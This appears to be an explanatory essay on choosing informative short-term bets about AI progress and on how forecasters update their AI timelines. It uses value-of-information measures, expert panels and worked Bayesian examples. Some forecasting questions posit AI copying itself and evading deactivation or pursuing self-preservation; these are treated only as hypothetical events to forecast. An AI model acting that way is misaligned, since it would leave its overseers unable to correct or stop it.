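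VOI = P(*C*) × D(P(*U*|*C*), P(*U*)) + P(not *C*) × D(P(*U*|not *C*), P(*U*)).

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the example of Alice, who thinks an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 20% likely. She gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, her probability of catastrophe will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. With base-10 logarithms, which the institute uses, the two divergences are 0.00797 and 0.00266, so

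VOI = 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00266 = 0.0045.

That number means little by itself, so the institute compares it with the VOI of learning whether the catastrophe will happen, which is the maximum possible. For Alice that maximum is 0.217, so the question about shutdown has 2.08% of the maximum VOI.

A question can have a low VOI even if one of its possible results would be shocking. Suppose one result would raise Alice's probability from 20% to 80%, but she thinks it only 0.5% likely. Another question has even odds of moving her up to 25% or down to 15%. The first question has 0.8% of the maximum VOI and the second has 1.6%, because the second is sure to change her probability, while the first will almost certainly leave it near 20%.

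Forecasters with extreme views can expect to learn very little from any question. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance cannot consistently think she has more than a 10% chance of one day raising that estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

VOI is calculated from the forecaster's own probability for the nearer event, which may be wrong. Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated the VOI of their questions for a group of sceptics, using the probabilities that more worried experts gave to the nearer events. For one question, about dangerous AI abilities, the median VOI rose about 120-fold. They see such gaps as opportunities for bets, since one side expects the other to be more surprised than the other side itself expects to be.

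### Value of discrimination

If two forecasters give *U* probabilities of *a* and *b*, the institute defines their disagreement as D(*a*, *b*) + D(*b*, *a*). VOD is their disagreement now minus the disagreement they should expect after learning whether *C* happened. Because they may disagree about how likely *C* is, the formula uses the geometric mean of their odds for *C* as a compromise. VOD is positive if the answer should bring them closer together and negative if it should drive them further apart.

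In another of the institute's examples, Alice and Bob disagree about whether AGI will arrive and whether AI will bring doom.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of AGI | 99% | 1% |
| Probability of doom | 60% | 1% |
| Probability of doom if AGI arrives | 60% | 60% |
| Probability of doom if it does not | 60% | 0.4% |

Their current disagreement is 1.281. If AGI arrives it will fall to zero, and if not it will rise to 1.530. Their odds on AGI are 99 to 1 and 1 to 99, so the compromise probability is 50%, and

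VOD = 1.281 − (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1.530) = 0.516,

or about 40% of the disagreement they started with.

Neither Alice nor Bob believes the 50% figure, however. Bob thinks AGI will almost certainly not arrive, so he should expect the disagreement to grow from 1.281 to about 1.515. A high VOD therefore doesn't guarantee that both forecasters expect their disagreement to shrink. The question also has no VOI for Alice, because she will put the probability of doom at 60% whatever the answer is.

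### What experts suggested asking

The institute tested whether interviews with experts could produce better questions than the ones people already forecast. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews of about an hour each with 21 experts and three superforecasters. Interviewees gave their probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would change it a great deal and were each at least 10% likely by some earlier date. There was a $1,000 prize for interviewees whose ideas led to the best questions.

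The researchers turned these ideas into 75 questions with resolution rules. They adjusted any threshold that made a yes or no answer too certain. Eight superforecasters then gave the probabilities needed to calculate VOI. The researchers compared 13 of the new questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Nine of the 13 new questions were more informative than any of the ten platform questions. But even the best, about AI causing large-scale deaths by 2050 and governments responding ineffectually, reached only 6.34% of the maximum value of information (VOI). The best platform question reached 0.28%, and another, about Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor's bet on whether a computer will pass the Turing test, reached 0.27%.

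The comparison somewhat favours the new questions, because nobody wrote the platform questions to be informative about extinction. People often forecast those because the answers matter in themselves. The ratings also came from only eight people, who mostly thought extinction very unlikely and made some of the ratings in under a minute. Still, a ninefold difference suggests that a question's popularity is a poor guide to how informative it is.

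Four of the five best questions were about AI causing harm, seeking power or making deadly germs easier to create. The other was about revenue from deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. Its informativeness was 1.68%, six times that of the best platform question.

### The sceptics and the concerned

In the institute's other study, people who disagreed looked for the questions themselves. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. Over eight weeks, the participants read, argued in writing and on video calls, and proposed short-term questions that might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Even so, the median sceptic's probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100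 rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell only from 25% to 20%.

One of the best questions the researchers found was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation. They calculated its effect on every pairing of a sceptic with a concerned participant. In the median pair, the sceptic (called Blake) put catastrophe at 0.2% and the concerned participant (Yael) at 22.9%. A yes would widen the 22.7-percentage-point gap to 30.3, mostly because Yael would become more worried, while a no would narrow it to 19.2. With a compromise probability of 22% for a yes, the expected narrowing is 5.35% on the institute's logarithmic measure, or about one percentage point.

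Blake and Yael would probably converge because nothing happened and Yael relaxed a little. A dramatic discovery would push them further apart.

Questions about what AI could do were mostly weaker at separating the rival views. The table gives median probabilities and the median pair's expected change in disagreement for questions resolving by 2030.

| Question | Concerned | Sceptics | Expected disagreement |
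|---|---|---|---|
| METR finds the dangerous abilities above | 25% | 1% | 5.4% narrower |
| AI robotics | 20% | 5% | 2.8% narrower |
| A 100-fold gain in AI efficiency within one month | 15% | 2% | 1.4% narrower |
| AI writes review articles and hit apps on its own | 20% | 5% | No change |
| AI coding | 65% | 70% | 1.0% wider |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% | 20% | 1.6% wider |

On coding and mathematics, the sceptics expected slightly more from AI than the concerned participants did, so neither result could have shown that the concerned group was right about AI's abilities and the sceptics wrong.

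These figures are rough because, with 11 people in each group, most of the rankings could have come out differently by chance. The answers also depended on how long people thought. In forecasts made in about ten minutes, the median concerned participant would have raised the probability of catastrophe to 37% if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate incidents. When participants spent about an hour on a version of the same question, the figure was 17%, below the original 25%. Perhaps with more time they considered that such incidents would alarm governments into acting.

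### A different target

Both studies looked at AI catastrophe or extinction by 2100. A benchmark score can be good evidence about how AI capability grows even if it is poor evidence about that outcome, because someone can expect very rapid growth and still think that people will keep AI under control. The low figures for coding and mathematics questions therefore don't show that benchmark bets are weak evidence about growth.

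A question can separate rival views of AI's effect on the economy without bringing forecasts of catastrophe closer together. One question asked participants whether the economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The median concerned participant gave this 43% and the median sceptic 2%. If it happens, the likelihood ratio between those forecasts will be over 20 to 1, which would be strong evidence about who understood AI's effect on the economy. Yet the median pair could expect the answer to increase their disagreement about catastrophe by 5.3%. One concerned participant explained that he would be somewhat reassured if humanity survived a year of such growth.

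The VOI formula works just as well when the target is a growth model. For example, let *U* be the claim that the superexponential model is right, and suppose a forecaster thinks it and the exponential model are equally likely. The exponential and superexponential models gave probabilities of 43% and 57% for the earlier one-year bet on METR's time horizon, so that bet has 1.4% of the maximum VOI for her. They gave 12% and 88% for the two-year bet, which has 47%. Uncertainty about the models' parameters would cut this to about 25%, still four times the figure for the best question in the conditional-trees study.

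That comparison makes the growth bet look better than it is in one respect, because it assumes that one of two precisely stated models is true. The people in the institute's studies had no such formulas for catastrophe and could imagine many ways the rest of the century could go.

### Short-term proxies

In *Creating short term proxies for long term forecasts*, a talk at the Global Priorities Institute, Tereick considers what makes an early question a good proxy for a later one. His example of a later question is whether AI will have superhuman abilities across a broad range of cognitive tasks in 50 years. The proxy is whether an AI will win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad within five years.

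He borrows two terms from medical testing. A proxy's sensitivity is the probability that it comes true if the later outcome will, and its specificity is the probability that it fails to come true if the later outcome won't. A perfect proxy has 100% for both. A proxy can easily achieve one by giving up the other. "Superhuman AI within five years" has perfect specificity as a proxy for superhuman AI within 50 years, but it misses every case in which the technology takes longer than five years.

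Sensitivity and specificity also give the likelihood ratios. A yes has a ratio of sensitivity/(1 − specificity) in favour of the later outcome, and a no has a ratio of specificity/(1 − sensitivity) against it. Suppose someone thought AI had a 95% chance of winning olympiad gold if superhuman AI was coming within 50 years, and a 70% chance if it wasn't. The sensitivity is then 95% and the specificity 30%. A gold medal has a likelihood ratio of only 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4, in favour of superhuman AI within 50 years. Failure to win gold would have had a ratio of 0.30/0.05, or 6, against it, so the question was a useful proxy for this person mainly because AI might have failed.

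Tereick proposes that experts write the proxies and forecasters estimate the probabilities, as McCaslin and colleagues did. A good forecaster may be better than an expert at judging how likely an event is, but she can't ask about a technical milestone she has never heard of. The organisers could calculate a proxy's value from the forecasters' estimates alone, so they could pay the experts without waiting for any result.

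He also conjectured that choosing proxies by their VOI would, at least sometimes, be equivalent to choosing them by how much they reduce disagreement, but he found that it isn't. The question about 15% growth, for example, had the highest VOI of any question for the concerned group, at 8.9% of the maximum, but a negative VOD for the median pair. Bettors should therefore decide in advance whether they want to learn about the future or reduce their disagreement.

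### Why good bets are hard to find

Although Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree strongly about the distant future, they had trouble finding a nearer event they disagreed about. According to *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, they also looked for claims that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, but found no clean disagreement on one that would resolve before what they half-jokingly called the end of the world.

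Yudkowsky had suggested several events that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. Christiano didn't expect the first, that ordinary good programmers would earn $10 million a year. He didn't expect the second, that someone would spend $10 trillion on training a single AI system, until after humanity had faced the main danger from AI. They did disagree about the third, that the world economy would double within a four-year period before the world ended. But Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet until the world was about to end, when he would have little use for the winnings. Christiano offered to bet on milder claims, such as training runs costing $1 billion, and remarked that results usually weaken a worldview modestly instead of refuting it.

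Even when people find a real disagreement, writing the resolution rule can remove much of it. Christiano felt confident that the hardest olympiad problems would be very hard for machines. But an AI could win gold in a lucky year without solving any of them, and it had four olympiads to try. He therefore had to give gold a much higher probability than he gave to an AI solving the hardest problems, and Yudkowsky's probability for gold was only twice his.

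The Forecasting Research Institute argues more generally that when people disagree a lot, any single question is unlikely to greatly reduce their disagreement, because if they knew of such a question, "they would already disagree less". They could study it now and argue about it with the evidence available. The disagreements that remain after eight weeks of discussion are the ones for which nobody has found such a question.

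A little algebra shows what a decisive question would require. Suppose two people agree on what each answer would mean for the later outcome. Then

gap about *U* = (P(*U*|*C*) − P(*U*|not *C*)) × gap about *C*.

If the answer to a question would shift both sides' probability of catastrophe by 50 percentage points, a 22.7-point gap on catastrophe implies a gap of roughly 45 points on the nearer event. The sceptics and the concerned did differ by 50 points or more on three questions, which were about mandatory testing of AI systems, a proposed set of AI policies, and published demonstrations of AI pursuing subgoals such as self-preservation. But the first and third had no VOI for the median member of either group, and the second had very little, so participants disagreed about these events without expecting the answers to change their forecasts of catastrophe much.

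Decisive questions are still possible under this argument. Alice and Bob have one because they disagree completely about AGI but agree on what its arrival would mean for Bob's view. A question can also separate two growth models if their formulas give different predictions before the deadline. The institute suggests that forecasts on better AI benchmarks may be more useful than the questions it tried.

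Scientists who design experiments to decide between theories have a similar problem. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a study from such a project in consciousness research, warns that looking for tests on which every theory makes a prediction can lead researchers to test side issues. Theories that a test does not directly address may need auxiliary assumptions to predict anything, and their supporters then have little confidence in the predictions. Christiano said much the same about the olympiad bet.

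Forecasters may also disagree about which questions are distinct. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* imagines two forecasters, Arjun and Bernice. Arjun thinks two questions are almost the same because one factor, such as the competence of institutions, decides both, while Bernice thinks they have separate causes. The post suggests that each should forecast the questions the other considers important, which may reveal where they differ. Comparing their forecasts would also show whether a planned set of bets amounts to several bets or one.

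### Choosing a bet

Bettors can check most of this before they bet. They should first write down the probability that each rival model gives to the result. If the probabilities are close, they will learn little from either outcome, even if they disagree strongly about 2040. If one outcome is nearly certain under both models, they can move the threshold, as McCaslin and colleagues did.

The rival models' growth curves take time to separate, so the benchmark must also have room for the score that the fastest one predicts at the deadline. Where possible, bettors should forecast the full score and each write down a range of likely values, so that forecasts are judged by how close they come. If they make several bets, they should take the earlier results into account when setting later probabilities.

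At least one question should be about real work, because people can agree on every benchmark and still disagree by decades about when AI will do most jobs. One option is to ask about revenue, which the eight superforecasters rated well. Another is to have an employer judge AI's work by the standard it applies to its own staff.

Two sample bets show how much the choice matters. All the probabilities in them are invented.

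The first bet is that some AI system will score at least 85% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of June 2027. It would barely separate the two models, even though the exam is famous and the best score in late 2026, 74.2%, leaves some doubt about the outcome. If the exponential model gives it 80% and the superexponential model 85%, a yes has a likelihood ratio of 1.06, and the expected evidence is about 0.01 bits. Because the exam is close to saturation, a few faulty questions could decide the outcome, as could a dispute over whether the system may use tools. A win would also be weak evidence about whether AI can do anyone's job.

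The second bet is on how many points Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index gains during 2027, with METR measuring the gain and including unreleased systems. One bettor expects the recent pace to continue and forecasts 29 points, while the other expects further acceleration and forecasts 40. Both forecasts have a standard error of 8 points, and the bettors agree to settle by the likelihood ratio of the actual gain. The expected evidence is about 1.4 bits, roughly a hundred times as much as in the first bet. A gain of 38 points would favour acceleration by 1.8 to 1, and a gain of 30 points would favour the steady pace by 2.2 to 1.

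They also ask whether, by the end of 2027, any public AI system will meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee on at least half of the office tasks that Hong tried. Someone who thinks benchmark scores reflect useful ability might give this a 60% chance, and someone who doubts it might give it 20%. A yes would then favour the first view by 3 to 1, and a no would favour the second by 2 to 1. Fast progress on the index would make a yes more likely, so each of them should state the probability of a yes for each of several possible gains on the index, then use the one that matches the actual gain.

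The second bet is harder to arrange. METR would need access to Anthropic's systems again, so the rule must cover what happens if METR doesn't get access, and the index would need benchmarks hard enough to register a gain of 40 points or more. The result would also describe only one company, whose progress may not be typical. The bet could not test the view that growth will level off after 2027, because someone who holds that view may also forecast 29 points.

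## How forecasters should update, and how they have

When a short-term bet resolves, a forecaster has to decide how far to move her forecast for something more distant, such as the year when AI can do all remote work. The calculation is easy if, before the result, she writes down how likely she thinks each model of AI progress is and how likely a yes would be under each one. Her probabilities for a yes should allow for factors outside the models, such as the chance that faulty marking will decide the bet. She then uses Bayes' rule to reweight the models after the result and recomputes her long-term forecast from the new weights.

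### A worked example

Suppose she is considering three models, which give different probabilities both to a yes and to a long-term milestone. All the numbers are invented.

| Model | Weight before | Probability of a yes | Probability of the milestone | Weight after a yes | Weight after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 50% | 50% | 30% | 53% | 48% |
| Superexponential | 30% | 65% | 60% | 41% | 20% |
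| S-curve | 20% | 15% | 5% | 6% | 32% |

Before the result, her probability for the milestone is the average of the models' probabilities, weighted by how much she believes each model:

0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 34%.

The same kind of average puts a yes at 47.5%. To reweight a model after a yes, she multiplies its old weight by the probability it gave to a yes and divides by 47.5%. The superexponential model, for example, goes from 30% to 0.3 × 0.65/0.475, or 41%. With the new weights, the milestone's probability is

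0.526 × 0.3 + 0.411 × 0.6 + 0.063 × 0.05 = 41%.

If the answer is no, the same steps give 28%. The exponential model's weight hardly changes either way, because the 50% probability it gave to a yes is close to the average. Nearly all of the change is in the weights of the other two models.

These moves would be too large if she had forgotten about auxiliary assumptions. If there is a 20% chance that something unrelated to the models decides the bet, with yes and no equally likely, the three probabilities of a yes become 50%, 62% and 22%, and her probability for the milestone moves only to 39% or 29%.

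The calculation can also make the updates too small, because it assumes that a result changes only the weights of the models and not what each model predicts. But a yes also suggests a shorter doubling time within the exponential model. Suppose that model has two equally likely versions. The fast version gives a 70% chance of a yes and a 45% chance of the milestone, and the slow version gives 30% and 15%. The averages are the same as before, but the probability of the milestone now rises to 44% after a yes and falls to 25% after a no.

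Reweighting doesn't show when the right model is missing from the list. Suppose the probability of a yes had been only 2%, 4% and 1% under the three models, giving it a one-in-forty chance overall. After a yes, the new weights would still add up to 100%, and the probability of the milestone would move to 43%, hardly more than after a less surprising yes. A forecaster who saw such an unlikely result should wonder whether any of her models is right.

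### Why expected updates cancel

Before the result, the forecaster should expect no change on average. In the example,

0.475 × 41% + 0.525 × 28% = 34%,

which is where she started. If she expected to go up after a yes and stay put after a no, her current forecast would already be too low. Others can use this rule to check updates that someone announces in advance.

Christiano announced his in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. If AI won olympiad gold, his probability of powerful AI by 2040 would go from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff, in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming abilities very quickly, from 30% to 50%. He gave no figures for what he would think if AI failed, but his 8% forecast for gold determines them. For powerful AI by 2040,

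0.08 × 40% + 0.92 × *x* = 25%,

so *x* is about 23.7%. For a hard takeoff it is about 28%.

A failure should therefore have moved him by less than two percentage points on either question, spread over four olympiads. When a consistent forecaster thinks an event is unlikely, her estimates usually drift slowly one way as it fails to happen and occasionally jump the other way when it does. Someone who saw only the drift could wrongly accuse her of always updating in the same direction.

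His figures, if consistent, also imply that he gave a gold medal about a 13% chance if a hard takeoff was coming and 6% if it was not. The 13% is close to the 16% that Yudkowsky gave.

Christiano also said in the announcement that he would update in the same direction, but less, if AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems. AI won gold only in 2025 and failed on problem 6, so it would be unfair to demand that he move all the way to 40%. He added that a gold medal would suggest his error bars were too narrow in general, including in his forecasts on other subjects.

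Even without betting, forecasters can commit to an interpretation of a result before they have any reason to explain it away. In a pilot survey by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute, 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would accelerate, and how society would change, given several hypothetical evaluation results.

The rule about cancelling also means that a forecaster should not be able to predict which way she will update next. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) collects forecasts from people who have published at least two. Most of them brought their dates for AGI closer in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 nearly everyone who updated pushed the date back, and between January and April 2026 everyone who updated brought it closer again. The chart is rough, because the forecasters define AGI differently and its author rounded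 their forecasts to four dates. Updating in the same direction does not break the rule, since the forecasters were all reacting to the same news. But the author sensibly concludes that if other people's histories suggest how he will update soon, he should take that as a reason to update now.

### Easy benchmark or fast progress?

A surprisingly high score can change a forecaster's mind about how hard the benchmark is, how fast AI is progressing, or what such scores mean for the world. Her long-term forecast should depend on how much of the surprise she attributes to each.

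In June 2022, after Google's Minerva system scored over 50% on MATH, Barnett explained how he had updated. He wrote that he had mainly learned that the dataset was surprisingly easy, not that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics. His median date for AGI had moved only a few years closer.

It is convenient to blame the benchmark after a bad result, but it can be correct. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 30% chance that a benchmark is easy and, independently, a 30% chance that AI progress is fast. She gives a score above 50% these invented probabilities:

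| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmark | 90% | 50% |
| Hard benchmark | 30% | 2% |

When the score comes in, her probability that the benchmark is easy rises to 72%, and her probability of fast progress rises to 56%. If she then reads the problems and finds that they are easy, her probability of fast progress falls to 44%. That reverses nearly half of the update but leaves her above the 30% she started with. On these numbers, Barnett was right to shrink his update rather than drop it.

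He based his explanation on facts that were true before Minerva existed. The old record was weak, and many of the problems were routine, including some that Wolfram Alpha, a calculating program, could solve. However, Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5* quotes the dataset's creators as saying that most of the problems need more than a straightforward use of standard school mathematics. They graded the problems from 1 to 5, and only 1,324 of the 5,000 test problems are at level 5, so a system could score over 50% without solving any of the hardest ones. Barnett had at first said that he wanted to see Minerva's results on the level 5 problems. This was a good test, because if easy problems explained the score, Minerva should have done much worse at that level.

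One of Barnett's opponents in the bet raised a better objection than bad faith. He accepted that the result mostly revealed what existing systems could already do, but thought that this should shorten Barnett's timelines too. If AI is already closer to a goal than someone believed, it will get there sooner than they expected, even at the same pace. Barnett replied that he had already assumed language models could do routine problems, so he learned little about AI from finding out that MATH was full of such problems. The opponent then offered to replace MATH, at the same odds, with a dataset as hard as Barnett had thought MATH was. Barnett declined, saying that he had been careless the first time and knew of no other good dataset. Accepting would have been the most convincing way to show that he believed his own explanation.

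The main weakness is that Barnett read the MATH problems only after AI did surprisingly well on them. If AI had done badly, he would have had no reason to check whether the dataset was harder than it looked. People who look for faults only in benchmarks whose results contradict their forecasts will update too little over time. Barnett did eventually examine all seven milestones, and concluded that the bet had been bad even for someone with medium or long timelines.

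The Epoch AI article on the 2025 olympiad had stronger grounds for blaming the choice of problems, because its writer had set out a few weeks earlier what the contest might show. Outsiders cannot always check whether the problems explain a result. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* imagines that a successor to o3-mini doubles its score to about 60%. Someone who cannot see the problems could not tell whether AI had begun to do mathematics at a researcher's level, or had improved only slightly on a benchmark that contains many unexpectedly simple problems.

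### Cotra's forecast for 2026

In January 2026, Cotra forecast in Planned Obsolescence the longest time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. If her uncertainty was lognormal, these figures implied only about a 1% chance of more than 100 hours. Within weeks, in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she guessed that the true figure at the end of the year would be over 100 hours, if METR could measure it.

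The cause was Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours. Cotra did not take that figure literally, because METR's error range was wide. She also looked at the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four of them reliably.

A simple extrapolation supports most of her revision. Starting from 12 hours and doubling every three and a half months, the horizon reaches nearly 90 hours after ten months. Starting from 5.3 hours, the bottom of METR's range, it still reaches almost 40 hours. Her old median was hard to defend from either starting point, but her new guess depended on the 12-hour figure being roughly right. If the horizon of a working week that Faisal reported in November means 40 hours, and the growth continues, the horizon will be around 50 hours at the end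 of the year, between her two forecasts. However, METR has changed its tasks since she made those forecasts.

Her probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2026 stayed at 10%, even though she raised her forecast for the horizon fourfold. She explained that after she published the 10%, other forecasters, including some who generally expect faster progress than she does, told her it seemed a bit high. The new results then made it feel about right to her again. She didn't say how much the other forecasters lowered her estimate or how much the results raised it, so nobody can check whether the two effects should have cancelled exactly.

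She explained why the two forecasts need not move together. Research requires judgement and creativity, and AI systems still seemed worse than people at both. She also doubted that a longer horizon would keep meaning the same thing. A team can divide up most projects that take months, though it can hardly split an hour of debugging. If AI systems can reliably do 80-hour tasks and some of them can manage the others, they might make progress on projects of any length. She thought this would not fully work, because dividing up a six-month project cleanly might take two months. To the extent that it does work, horizons could grow superexponentially from then on, even if the underlying technology kept improving at the same pace.

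### Greenblatt's changes of direction

In July 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was wondering whether to expect unusually fast AI progress that year and the next. Before he changed his mind, he wrote down how OpenAI's forthcoming GPT-5 would test the idea. He forecast that the model would have a time horizon of 2.75 hours. A time horizon of more than six hours would mean that fast progress had arrived, and one below the trend would be strong evidence against it. He warned that METR could hardly tell two hours from three.

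METR's figure was 2 hours 17 minutes. After the release, Greenblatt cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. He explained that he expected the horizon to double about every 170 days. For AI to reach 80% success on month-long tasks by the start of 2028, the horizon would have to double every 96 days, which he thought only 25% likely. Even then, he expected it to take more than a year to automate research engineering, and perhaps another 3 to 18 months to automate the rest of the research.

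The same evidence arguably should have raised Greenblatt's forecast for 2033. Progress in 2025 was at or above the trend, which made continued growth more likely and an S-curve about to level off less likely. Greenblatt saw some force in this argument but thought the lack of a big jump outweighed it. A commenter asked whether he was reading too much into one system, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap rather than impressive. That is a fair worry, although he was also drawing on several earlier systems that had disappointed him.

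He reversed himself in early 2026. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE means software engineering), he put the probability of full automation by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, almost twice his previous figure. Several new systems in a row had beaten his expectations. AI agents he ran on two very large programming projects had also done what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work.

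He identified one specific mistake. He had expected the 50% time horizon on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but now thought it was about 20 times as long. On such tasks an AI system can write its own tests and keep correcting its work until it passes, so its errors seldom make it fail. But he also reported that AI systems still had poor judgement, which seemed to be improving more slowly than their other abilities, and that little of the research at AI companies consists of tasks this easy to check.

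Greenblatt also warned against counting the same evidence twice. More useful AI systems speed up AI research, but his forecasts already assumed that progress would accelerate as AI approached full automation. If useful systems arrived earlier than he expected, he could forecast the resulting acceleration earlier too, but he could not then predict even faster progress simply because AI helps with research.

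A rough way to check whether someone's forecasts move too much is to compare the size of the moves with the fall in uncertainty. A probability *p* has an uncertainty of *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. When a consistent forecaster moves from *p* to *q*, the average of (*q* − *p*)² equals the average fall in her uncertainty. Greenblatt went from 25% to 15% and then to about 26%, the figure he gave in a footnote for full automation. The squares of these moves add up to 0.022, but his uncertainty rose slightly, from 0.188 to 0.192. By this measure his forecasts moved too much, but two moves are far too few to establish a habit, and even a perfectly consistent forecaster will sometimes get evidence that points one way and then the other.

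He says his numbers are unstable and had moved a moderate amount in a week merely because he thought about them more. If a forecaster's estimate can shift by several points after a few days' reflection, a benchmark bet that should move it by one point will have no visible effect.

### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel changed its mind much less over the same period. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, its members forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These averages include only the 264 people who answered both times, so the rise cannot come from a change in membership. Of these participants, 15% raised their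 forecast by more than one level, but 11% lowered it by that much.

The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon at 80% success do not fit any simple growth model. The median expert's forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026 meant doubling about every seven months from the April record. But the median expert gave only a 50% chance that AI would reach eight hours by the end of 2030, and getting from 3.4 to 8 hours in those four years means doubling every 39 months. For superforecasters, who expected eight hours by 2028, the doubling time is about 20 months. These are medians over many people, so they need not describe any one person's view. Still, a group extrapolating a growth curve would not expect growth to slow so sharply right after 2026. Perhaps the members relied on recent results for the near date and on general caution for the distant one. If so, they could learn little from a surprise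 on the first question about how to revise their answer to the second, because no model connects the two.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project, by contrast, publishes its model and revises it often, but several of its largest revisions came from changed assumptions rather than new results. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's previous model had. A large part of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

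Two months later, the project compared real events with its *AI 2027* scenario. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes the method, which is to write a detailed scenario, wait, measure how fast events are moving compared with it, and stretch or shrink the rest of the scenario to match. Progress on the measurable predictions was at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, an event the scenario placed in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would take 21/0.65, or about 32 months, and arrive in December 2027.

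The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. The project averaged within categories and then across them, because seven of its 15 predictions were about computing power and it did not want those to dominate. The median of the individual predictions was 84%, which would bring the same event forward to May 2027. The predictions were also less definite than they seemed, and anyone betting on the time-horizon forecast would first have had to agree on which curve to use. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the project's original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on its published chart, which contained an error.

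Stretching a scenario also assumes that its curve has the right shape. Suppose the scenario follows the superexponential curve from the earlier illustration, with a first doubling time of 4.3 months and each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before, while real growth is exponential. Reality would be at 91% of the scenario's pace after one year, 80% after two and 70% after three. A forecaster who measured 91% and assumed it would last would expect the scenario's later milestones too soon. She can use this method to measure how far reality lags behind the scenario, but she needs rival models to judge why it does.

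By April 2026 the project's forecast dates had moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of how long the time horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland, after METR changed its task set and measured new systems. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

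The shorter doubling time is a revision about pace based on data that anyone could check, while the lower requirement reflects a judgement about what scores mean. In a rough calculation that assumes plain exponential growth from 1.5 hours and a working year of 2,000 hours, Kokotajlo's two changes together bring the date forward by about two years. The lower requirement accounts for between a quarter and a little over a third of that, depending on which change is applied first. His actual model is more complicated, but the calculation suggests that most of his update followed from measured results.

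In August the project stopped relying mainly on the time horizon. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explained that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and that people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend is. The update added two measures, AI companies' revenue and the one its authors preferred, "coding uplift", which is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated uplift at 2, expected the amount above 1 to double every five months, and thought an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to May 2028.

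Uplift is closer to what the forecasters care about, but it is harder to measure. Anthropic's staff had reported an average uplift of 4, while a METR study had found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would delay Kokotajlo's date by a year. The new measures barely changed the project's dates. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave almost the same answer, and became slightly more confident. The authors acknowledged that they might have leaned towards their existing views when choosing the inputs, though they had tried not to look at the results first.

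The next result was METR's November report on Anthropic, which tentatively put AI's share of the acceleration at 80%. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took the report to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a figure that high by November.

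They responded with a version of the reweighting procedure. Their model generates many possible futures, and they kept those that matched METR's estimate. In these, the median date for a "Superhuman AI Researcher" was February 2027. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. Keeping only the futures in which AI was also speeding up progress 1.2-fold in May gave later dates, because the speedup had to be growing more slowly in those futures.

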